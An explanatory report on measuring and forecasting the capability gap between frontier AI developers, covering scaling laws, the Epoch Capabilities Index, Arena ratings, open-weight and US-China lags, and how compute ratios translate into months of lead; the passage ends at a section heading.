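# The capability gap between leading AI models: how fast it can grow, and what compute and spending plans imply

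## What a capability gap is and what drives it

The capability gap between two AI models is the difference in their measured performance on the same date. The gap between two developers is the difference between their best models. Analysts often express this gap as a lead, which is the number of months the trailing developer needs to reach the leader's present level. The frontier is the best capability score that any model has reached by a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near that score. A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models, and other developers in the United States, China and elsewhere trail them by varying amounts.

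The size of the gap affects how governments can regulate AI and who controls access to it. If rivals always catch up within months, a rule that binds only the leader achieves little, and regulators would need either the cooperation of many developers or controls on chips, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. If the leader stays far ahead, a few owners of computing power decide who may use the strongest systems and on what terms.

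### How developers make a frontier model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are made up of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training changes these numbers gradually to improve the network's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, divides the work into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other material. In pretraining, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but still needs refinement.

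Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward when it succeeds. Reinforcement learning works especially well when software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and developers have used it to train models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models need more inference compute, which is the computing used to run a model after training. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They may then keep the model for their own staff, sell access to it over the internet while keeping the weights private (a closed-weight model), or publish the weights for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model).

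Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a shorter version in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*: build a large computer, pretrain a model on it, then use other techniques to draw out what the model can already do. The order matters for forecasting because developers spend money on chips long before a model exists, and months can pass after pretraining ends before customers first use the model.

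### Chips, algorithms and data

Three inputs make each new model better than the last. The first is chips, and the money to buy and power them. Researchers measure a chip's work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a figure of fivefold annual growth in training compute for the largest models between 2010 and 2022. It attributes a factor of 1.4 to better chips for the same price and the remaining factor of about 3.6 to higher spending.

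Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues use a figure of 2.8 times a year for this gain. Multiplied by the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, it gives about fourteenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data since some reference date. These are averages from past years, and a particular company in 2026 may be far above or below them. They suggest that a developer whose budget never rose would still increase its effective compute almost fourfold each year.

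Data is harder to reduce to one number. Developers now use far more of it to train a model of a given size. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight language models grew by a factor of 3.1 a year from 2022. Developers also make data artificially. One method, distillation, can directly affect the gap because it lets a trailing developer train its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

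A capability gap comes from advantages that one developer has and another lacks. Cheaper chips help everyone who can buy them, and published algorithms help everyone who reads the papers, but a large budget helps only the developer that has it. Fogelson and colleagues treat algorithmic progress as available to all developers in their calculations, though they acknowledge that companies can keep methods and data secret. On the simplest account, unequal spending creates the gap and secrecy widens it.

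### Why each step costs a multiple of the last

Capability rises fairly regularly with spending, but each gain takes a large increase in spending. The regularity shows up in a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it did not see in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) described how this loss falls as training compute grows. Each time a developer multiplies training compute by the same factor, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by the same fraction. No amount of training removes the rest, because text is never fully predictable.

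With the exponent Gundlach and colleagues use, ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the removable loss. If a model starts with 100 units of removable loss, ten times the compute leaves 70, a hundred times leaves 49, and a thousand times leaves 34. The third tenfold increase adds a hundred times as much compute as the first but removes half as much loss. Fogelson and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to errors on a task and find that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute.

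Indices that combine many tests behave similarly. Fogelson and colleagues cite work in which a general capability score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal step in the score requires multiplying compute by the same factor. OpenAI's model names reflect this pattern. *GPT 4.5* quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase in compute.

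This means a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is some number of points behind, not a tenth as capable. The gap stays constant as long as the compute ratio holds and the two have equally good algorithms, but the leader has to spend more and more to maintain it. If the rival spends $100 million on a model and the leader $1 billion, the difference is $900 million. When both budgets have grown tenfold, the difference is $9 billion.

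Scaling laws are patterns found in data and are far less firmly established than the laws of physics, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) stresses this caution for the exponents in particular. Loss predicts usefulness even less reliably. In figures OpenAI published in November 2026, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's private code and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He adds that chain-of-thought reasoning, which made models much more capable, does not lower the loss at all.

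A developer's pace can also change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. It finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-running research and investment in compute. The series covers only 13 models from one company, so the exact multiple deserves little weight, but extending the earlier line into 2026 would have badly underestimated OpenAI's progress.

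### Four comparisons that people confuse

"The gap is closing" can refer to at least four pairs of competitors, and evidence about one pair is often of little use for judging another.

Investors usually think of the capability gap as the gap between the leading company and the second, and the lead changes hands quickly. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, from April 2026, describes OpenAI giving way to Google and Google to Anthropic within about half a year, though much of its evidence concerns revenue and market share, which can move without any change in the models. The November releases are better evidence. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to between 9 and 18 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini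 4 Carbon on one widely used index. When releases are this close together, which company counts as the leader can depend on the week in which they are compared.

Comparisons of closed and open-weight models measure how long it takes before anyone can download a capability that one company sells. Epoch AI put this lag at an average of four months for the period from January 2026. The figure compares the best open-weight model with the best closed one, regardless of who made them, so it does not measure how far the second closed developer is behind the first.

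People often use the open-weight lag to estimate the gap between American and Chinese developers, because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. But Meta, an American company, published the weights of its Llama models, and some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026. When the best Chinese model is closed, the open-weight lag overstates how far China is behind.

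The last comparison, modelled by Gundlach and colleagues, is between a developer who spends $1,000 on training every year and one who multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They estimate that the difference in loss peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was last enough to train the best model. It then shrinks because each increase in the larger budget reduces loss by less than the one before. With an older and flatter scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years.

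Whether that convergence matters depends on what the user values. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct. Success cannot exceed 100 per cent, so cheap models eventually come close enough. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the AI can finish with tolerable reliability. That length has no ceiling, so the developer that spends more can keep widening its lead. Chess has reached the end point of the first pattern, since a cheap phone now beats the world champion and a stronger engine makes no difference to a human opponent. Little of this applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose budgets are both large and growing.

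### Released models and models inside companies

All four comparisons usually rest on models that outsiders can test. Companies also have models that outsiders cannot test, and the gap between those may be larger or smaller. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* reports that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, an early reasoning model, secret for ten months. A comparison of released models during those months would have understated OpenAI's lead, unless its rivals had equally good unreleased models.

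Redwood Research adds that companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training. A recent exception is an Anthropic model known only as Model 2, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers alongside the company's Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, in the trade publication SC Media, describes Model 2 as noticeably better than Mythos 5 and heavily used by Anthropic's staff, though a smaller advance than an earlier model in the series was. Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it had no plans to release it, according to *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos*, on the Spanish technology site Xataka. So even Anthropic may lack the scores needed for a proper comparison.

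Some models are available only to vetted customers. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to organisations that pass a verification process, and OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Forecasters have to specify whether "released" models include these.

### One gap in three units

There are three common ways to express the gap between two given models: in points on an index, in months of lead, and as a compute ratio, which is the leader's training compute divided by the rival's. These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same gap. To see how, we can imagine two companies, Alder and Birch, and an index on which ten times the effective compute adds 10 points.

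| | January, year 1 | January, year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's best model | 150 points | 162 points |
| Birch's best model | 140 points | 150 points |
| Gap in points | 10 | 12 |
| Birch's pace in the coming year | 10 points a year | 24 points a year |
| Alder's lead | 12 months | 6 months |
| Alder's training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Birch's training compute | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
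| Compute ratio | 10 | 10 |

At the start, the companies have equally good algorithms, and the whole gap comes from compute. During the year, both multiply their training compute by five. Birch's algorithms become twice as efficient, so its effective compute grows tenfold and it gains 10 points. Alder's become 3.2 times as efficient, so its effective compute grows sixteenfold and it gains 12 points. Then Birch opens a large new data centre and starts to improve faster. Alder can now correctly tell its investors that the gap in points has widened by a fifth, while Birch can correctly tell its own that it has halved Alder's lead in time. An official who tracks only training compute correctly sees no change in the ratio between them.

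Real figures diverge in the same way. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched a score that a closed model first reached only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 9 points higher. A lead here means the time open-weight developers will take to make up those 9 points, which the 3.4 months do not measure.

### What a forecaster has to work out

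Predicting the gap starts with measuring its present size, which requires choosing an index and estimating its error. The next step is to estimate how many months of lead a developer gains from having ten times its rival's compute. That estimate assumes everything else is equal, which it never is. A forecast therefore also has to consider how fast rivals narrow the gap by other means, such as distillation or hiring the leader's staff, and whether AI systems that do AI research could let the leader pull away.

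A forecaster also has to estimate how much training compute the leader's announced spending will buy, and by what date, and when the company can release the resulting model, given the testing it needs and the chance of a pause. Companies make claims about all this in fundraising documents, and the forecaster has to check them. For instance, Anthropic told investors in a 2023 pitch deck that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The forecaster then has to put a probability on a gap of a given size by a given date, and specify how the forecast will be scored.

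## Measuring the gap between leading models

Measuring a gap requires choosing two parties to compare, a metric, and a way to date each model, usually by its public release. The parties can be two companies, two countries, or closed and open-weight developers. The vertical gap is the difference in capability on a given day, in points on the metric. The horizontal gap is a length of time, and it can be either the rival's lag, which is the time since the leader reached the rival's current score, or the leader's lead, which is the time until the rival reaches the leader's current score. Only the lag can be calculated on that day, because the lead depends on when the rival catches up.

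The best closed model released by 28 May 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI fits from results on many benchmarks. The best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 151.6, so the vertical gap was 7.8 points. The closed frontier had been below 151.6 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5. The lag, counted from the day before that release to 28 May, was 192 days, or 6.3 months. The lead was still unknown, because it depended on when an open-weight model would reach 159.4.

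### How the index works

Raw scores from different benchmarks are not comparable. In Epoch AI's published results, GPT-5 mini scored 78 per cent on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19 per cent on the much harder FrontierMath. Comparing two models that took different tests is like comparing two students who sat different exams, so the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing.

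Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. An S-shaped curve joins them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. If a model improves from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

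None of these values is known in advance, so the fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing values that make the whole table of observed scores plausible. This is possible because the sets of tests taken by different models overlap. If one model has taken only hard tests and another only easy ones, the scores of a third model that has taken both kinds show how much harder the hard ones are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is the paper behind the index. A June 2026 copy of Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41.

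The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, because a score near either end of the scale gives little information about the model's relative capability. The fit does not use a model's release date, maker or training compute, so a steady rise over time comes from the data, not from an assumption of the method.

Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score follows from those two. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 10-point step should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but a score means nothing in isolation. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. If that still held, an 8-point gap would be about a threefold difference in task length.

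A single number per model also hides differences between fields, and a highly specialised model can score low despite excelling at its speciality. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the fitted difficulties and slopes but re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks of one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. A forecaster who cares about one field should measure the gap there, although the estimate will be noisier because it uses fewer scores.

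### How small a gap the index can detect

Every score has a margin of error. In a table that covers releases up to August 2026, Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. If the two errors were independent and roughly bell-shaped, the chance that Fable 5 is the more capable model would be about 61 per cent. Under the same assumptions, two models with intervals this wide would have to be about 4.4 points apart for there to be a 95 per cent chance that the higher-scoring one is more capable. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 4.4 points is nearly four months of progress.

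The errors are not independent, because both models have taken many of the same tests and both intervals describe a position relative to the same two anchor models. Shared errors cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so the real threshold is probably lower than 4.4 points. In its study of open-weight models, Epoch AI accounted for this by drawing random samples of the benchmark scores, refitting the index on each sample, and comparing the two models within the same refit. Checking whether two published intervals overlap is a cruder test and will often miss a real difference.

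Scores also change without a model being retested, because Epoch fits the index to all its data at once, so new models and benchmarks shift old results. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the index included seven newly added benchmarks by early July 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex by 156.6 to 155.9 in the May table, but trails it by 154.6 to 156.2 in the later one.

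When the gap between two models is large, a revision to the table is less likely to reverse their order, but it can still change the size of the gap. GPT-5.5 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points in the May table and leads by 10.7 in the later one. At 14 points a year, that 2.9-point change equals about two and a half months of progress, though neither company did anything to cause it. The intervals are also hard to compare across editions. Kimi K2.6's ran from 148.4 to 159.3 in May and from 149.4 to 152.6 in the later table, which is less than a third as wide. Anyone who tracks a gap over time should take every score from one edition of the table, and anyone who bets on a gap should specify the edition beforehand.

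### How long leaders have stayed in front

GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest run, at 98 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus through June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, which suggests more turnover among companies than there was. The later score table also has 17 leading models after GPT-4, ending with Claude Fable 5, but in eight of those cases OpenAI overtook its own model, so the leading company changed nine times. OpenAI led without a break for about seven months, from o3 in April 2025 until Gemini 3 Pro in November, and again for about six months, from GPT-5.2 Pro in December until Fable 5 in June 2026.

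A model's time at the top is therefore a poor measure of its maker's lead. GPT-5 led for 61 days before GPT-5 Pro replaced it, but no other company's model scored above GPT-5 until Gemini 3 Pro, released 103 days after GPT-5. Measured as the time until another company released a higher-scoring model, and using the later table's scores, OpenAI's lead was 3.4 months with GPT-5, 4.1 months with GPT-5.2 Pro, 3.2 months with GPT-5.4 Pro and 1.5 months with GPT-5.5 Pro.

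These figures have the same weakness as the tenure record, because any higher score counts as overtaking, however small the margin. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.1 points of GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days. If it had scored slightly higher, the 4.1-month figure would have been 1.8 months. Epoch says several periods at the top would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes.

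### Why eight points can be a four-month lag

The best-known figures for open-weight models come from a study credited to Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards in the June 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11, and lagged by four months. These two figures seem inconsistent, because at 14 to 15 points a year, a gain of 8 points should take 6.4 to 6.9 months.

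The 8 points are easy to check from the scores published with the study.

| Period in 2026 | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | 7.7 |
| 27 January–4 February | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 6.0 |
| 5–18 February | GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 7.7 |
| 19 February–4 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 8.4 |
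| 5 March–6 April | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 9.5 |
| 7–19 April | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | GLM-5.1 (149.9) | 7.8 |
| 20–22 April | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | 6.1 |
| 23 April–28 May | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | 7.8 |

Weighting each row by its number of days gives an average of 8.1, so the discrepancy must come from how the study counts months.

A strict count of the lag would go back to the last day on which the frontier was no higher than the open-weight model's score. Under that rule, a difference too small for the index to detect can change the lag by two months, as the row for 7–19 April shows. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150. The strict lag on 19 April therefore ran back to the day before GPT-5's release in August 2025, which is 8.4 months. If GLM-5.1 had scored 0.07 points more, it would have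 counted as level with the frontier until GPT-5 Pro came out in October, and the lag would have been 6.4 months.

The study avoids this by counting the open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it beats that leader in at least 5 per cent of the refits. The lag is then measured from the last day on which the frontier was not significantly better. Suppose that on 28 May Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, passed this test against GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.2, but not against later leaders. The lag would start on 4 February, the day before GPT-5.3 Codex overtook GPT-5.2 Pro, and would be 3.7 months, compared with 6.3 months under the strict rule.

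Epoch AI reports that the average lag would grow from four months to six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. That accounts for most of the discrepancy. Rounding could account for the rest, since an average gap of 7.5 points at 15 points a year is exactly six months. The frontier also moves in steps, staying flat between releases. Under the strict rule, an open-weight model's lag therefore starts only when the next leader appeared, whereas a straight trend line would have passed the model's score some weeks earlier.

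Six months is the better figure for a forecast that multiplies months by points per year. The four-month estimate also gets shorter as the scores get noisier, because a model with a wide error band can plausibly match more of the earlier leaders. A new open-weight model with few benchmark results could appear to close the gap simply because little is known about it.

An earlier study by the same institute found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The rise to four months is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind, because the later window is only five months long and only four open-weight models in the table above determine the result. There is stronger evidence that both figures are too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests,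 and closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

### Arena ratings and the gap between the United States and China

Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model depends only on the difference d between the two ratings:

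chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give 50 per cent, and a difference of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses these ratings to compare countries and concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. With a 39-point difference, voters should prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. In February 2025 the difference was 5 points, or fewer than 51 wins in 100 for the higher-rated model.

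Stanford's report expresses the 39 points as a lead of 2.7 per cent, which is 39 divided by 1,464. This percentage has no useful meaning because the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary, so the win rate is the better figure to quote. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6 per cent without changing any win rate.

In the same ratings, the gap between closed and open-weight models has changed over time in a way that roughly agrees with the index. In May 2023 the best closed model was 174 points ahead of the best open-weight model, enough to win about 73 votes in 100. The gap had narrowed to 7 points, or 51 votes in 100, by August 2024, and had widened to 49 points, or 57 votes in 100, by March 2026.

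The two metrics disagree sharply on China's relative position. According to the later table, the best American model on the ECI in mid-March 2026 was GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6, and the best Chinese model was Kimi K2.5 at 148.2, a gap of about 10 points. The disagreement may be partly because the table has no score for Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, but the metrics also measure different things. Arena's voters can reward only the differences they notice, and two competent answers to an everyday question may look equally good even if one model is far better at long or difficult work. The ECI excludes Arena-style ratings because its method needs scores between 0 and 1, so the two metrics are separate pieces of evidence.

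The American lead on the ECI is directly measurable from past releases. For each American model that set a record, the lead is the time until a Chinese developer first released a model that scored at least as high.

| American model | Score | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 7.2 |
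| o3 | 147.1 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |

The leads range from about five to nine and a half months and average about seven. The later ones look shorter partly because the table includes a lead only once it has ended, so the only recent models in it are those that were matched quickly. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, was released on 5 March 2026, and no Chinese model had matched it by the start of August. Small differences in estimated scores can also change the length of a lead. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed o3's score by 0.6 points in December 2025. If it had matched that score, o3's lead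 would have been 7.5 months instead of 9.4.

A seven-month gap is still hard to reconcile with Stanford's conclusion that the gap has "effectively closed". That conclusion may be close enough for someone choosing a chatbot, but the ECI table is a much better guide for estimating when a Chinese developer will reproduce a particular American capability, because it measures elapsed time directly and draws on difficult tasks.

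### Scores that mislead

A gap can seem to close because the test has become too easy. On the ARC-AGI curve described earlier, two models with capabilities of 141.4 and 149.4, on either side of the benchmark's difficulty, have predicted scores of about 30 and 70 per cent. If both improve by the same amount, to 160 and 168, their predicted scores are 95.5 and 99.1 per cent. The difference in scores shrinks from about 40 percentage points to less than 4, although the models are still 8 index points apart.

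This saturation is common and typically happens within one to three years of a benchmark's release. A forum post, *A benchmark is a sensor*, explains a trade-off in designing benchmarks. A test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive, but only for models near that level. Varying the difficulty widely lets the test cover a wider range of models, but leaves few questions at any one level, so the results are noisier. Combining many benchmarks avoids some of this trade-off, as long as someone keeps adding hard ones.

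A model's score also depends on the test harness, the software that presents the tasks, passes the model's actions back to the test and controls which information from earlier steps the model can use. Suppose a model scores 63 per cent with a standard harness used for all developers' models, and 95 per cent with a harness its developer designed for it. A rival that scores 50 per cent with the standard harness is 13 percentage points behind when both models use that harness, but a careless comparison with the leader's higher score would put the gap at 45 points.

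Both of the leader's scores would be valid. The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between models, while the other may come closer to what a customer gets from the developer's full product. The comparison is biased when a developer reports its own model's score under favourable conditions and its rival's under ordinary ones. Stanford HAI notes that non-standard prompting makes comparisons unreliable, and that independent testers have sometimes found lower scores than developers reported. To limit this bias, Epoch runs some of its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards.

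Developers can also tune a model to the test. Critics accused Meta in 2025 of using special variants of Llama 4 to climb the rankings and of possibly training on test data, which Meta disputed. Singh and colleagues, cited in Stanford's report, found that training on more Arena-style conversations improves results on tests derived from Arena, so a high Arena rating may partly reflect such training.

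Dates also introduce errors, because sources disagree even about when a model was released. Stanford's timeline puts Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, while Epoch AI has 31 March in one table and 9 April in another. A difference of two weeks matters a good deal when measuring a lead of six weeks, though hardly at all for a lag of seven months.

The time between training and release is a larger source of error. The lag between release dates equals the lag in training only if both developers wait equally long before release. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished pretraining the model. If a rival had released an equally good model four months after GPT-4, but only one month after training it, the lag by release date would be four months. The rival would have finished training about ten months after OpenAI (four plus seven minus one).

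## What a compute advantage is worth in months

Past releases show how long rivals took to catch up with earlier models. A forecast of the next lead has to start from something people can estimate before the model exists, usually compute. If a company will soon train with twice its rival's compute, the forecaster has to convert that advantage into months. This requires a short formula and two growth rates, one of which is very uncertain.

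### From a ratio to months

Suppose two developers have equally good algorithms and data, and the leader trains its best model with k times the rival's compute. The rival then has 1/k of the leader's effective compute. If the rival's effective compute grows by a factor of G every year, it grows by G^t in t years, and the rival reaches the leader's present level when G^t equals k. Taking logarithms gives t, and multiplying by 12 turns years into months:

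lead in months = 12 × ln k / ln G

G is the product of two rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A common estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year, which means that each year developers need a third as much compute to reach the same capability. G is therefore 5 × 3 = 15. The fivefold figure already includes better chips. On the same dashboard, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, which together imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year.

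With G = 15, twice the compute is worth 12 × 0.69 / 2.71, or 3.1 months, and ten times the compute is worth 10.2 months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead, G is 30 and the same advantages are worth 2.4 and 8.1 months. The table gives the lead in months for a wider range of assumptions, with training compute growing fivefold a year in every case.

| Algorithmic gain per year | G | Lead if k = 2 | Lead if k = 5 | Lead if k = 10 |
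|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| 3-fold | 15 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 6-fold | 30 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 10-fold | 50 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 50-fold | 250 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The lead depends on the logarithms of k and G, so even large errors in either have a limited effect on the estimate. Doubling the assumed rate of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixfold shortens every lead by only a fifth. At G = 15, overestimating k by 50% adds 1.8 months to the estimated lead, whether the true ratio is 2 or 10. This error is small when the ratio is 10 but serious when it is 2, because the lead itself is much shorter.

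A given compute ratio is also worth more months when the whole field slows down, because the rival then needs longer to make the same progress. Such a slowdown could come soon. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the largest training runs can keep growing fivefold a year only by running longer or using a rising share of the world's chips. If growth in training compute fell to 2.5-fold a year, twice the compute would be worth 4.1 months and ten times the compute would be worth 13.7 months.

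### How well anyone knows the growth rates

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fourfold to sixfold a year, with a 90 per cent interval. Earlier estimates were slightly lower. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended four to five, and the two MIT papers discussed below used five in 2025 and 4.1 in 2026. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the value of a tenfold compute advantage varies only from 9.6 months at sixfold compute growth to 11.1 months at fourfold.

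A bigger problem is that the trend is based on models whose compute outsiders could estimate, and they have few such estimates for the closed models of 2026. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is still that of Grok 4, a mid-2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the trend had continued for the 16 months to November 2026, the largest run would now be above 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The table behind Epoch AI's study of open-weight models leaves training compute blank for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026. The fivefold rate is therefore an extrapolation for the models that matter most to a forecaster.

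Individual companies also depart from the trend. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Applying fivefold annual growth to GPT-4.5 would have wrongly predicted an increase.

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, collects published estimates, whose central values for pretraining range from threefold to about twentyfold a year. The best-known threefold estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho, has a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. In the table above, a tenfold compute advantage is worth 12 months if algorithmic progress is twofold a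 year and 5 months if it is fiftyfold.

Several estimates made by different methods are near threefold a year, but their agreement is weaker than it looks, because a fall in the cost of running models is different from a fall in the compute needed to train them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score, which has fallen five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. It then restricts the data to open models, to remove the effects of competition, and divides out cheaper hardware, which leaves a fall of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

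The estimates vary so much because researchers have few models to work with and must make strong assumptions to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes one method, which estimates how much capability compute adds within a family of models trained by the same recipe, then attributes the remaining improvement over time to algorithms. The resulting estimate of algorithmic progress ranges from none to fiftyfold a year, depending on which of three families is used to estimate the effect of compute. Limiting the calculation to the models with the best algorithms at each date gives about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

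Threefold is thus more a convention than a well-established figure. It is also towards the slow end of the evidence, so forecasts that use it will tend to overstate the value of a compute advantage. Running every calculation at both threefold and tenfold is a sensible precaution.

### When the ratio keeps growing

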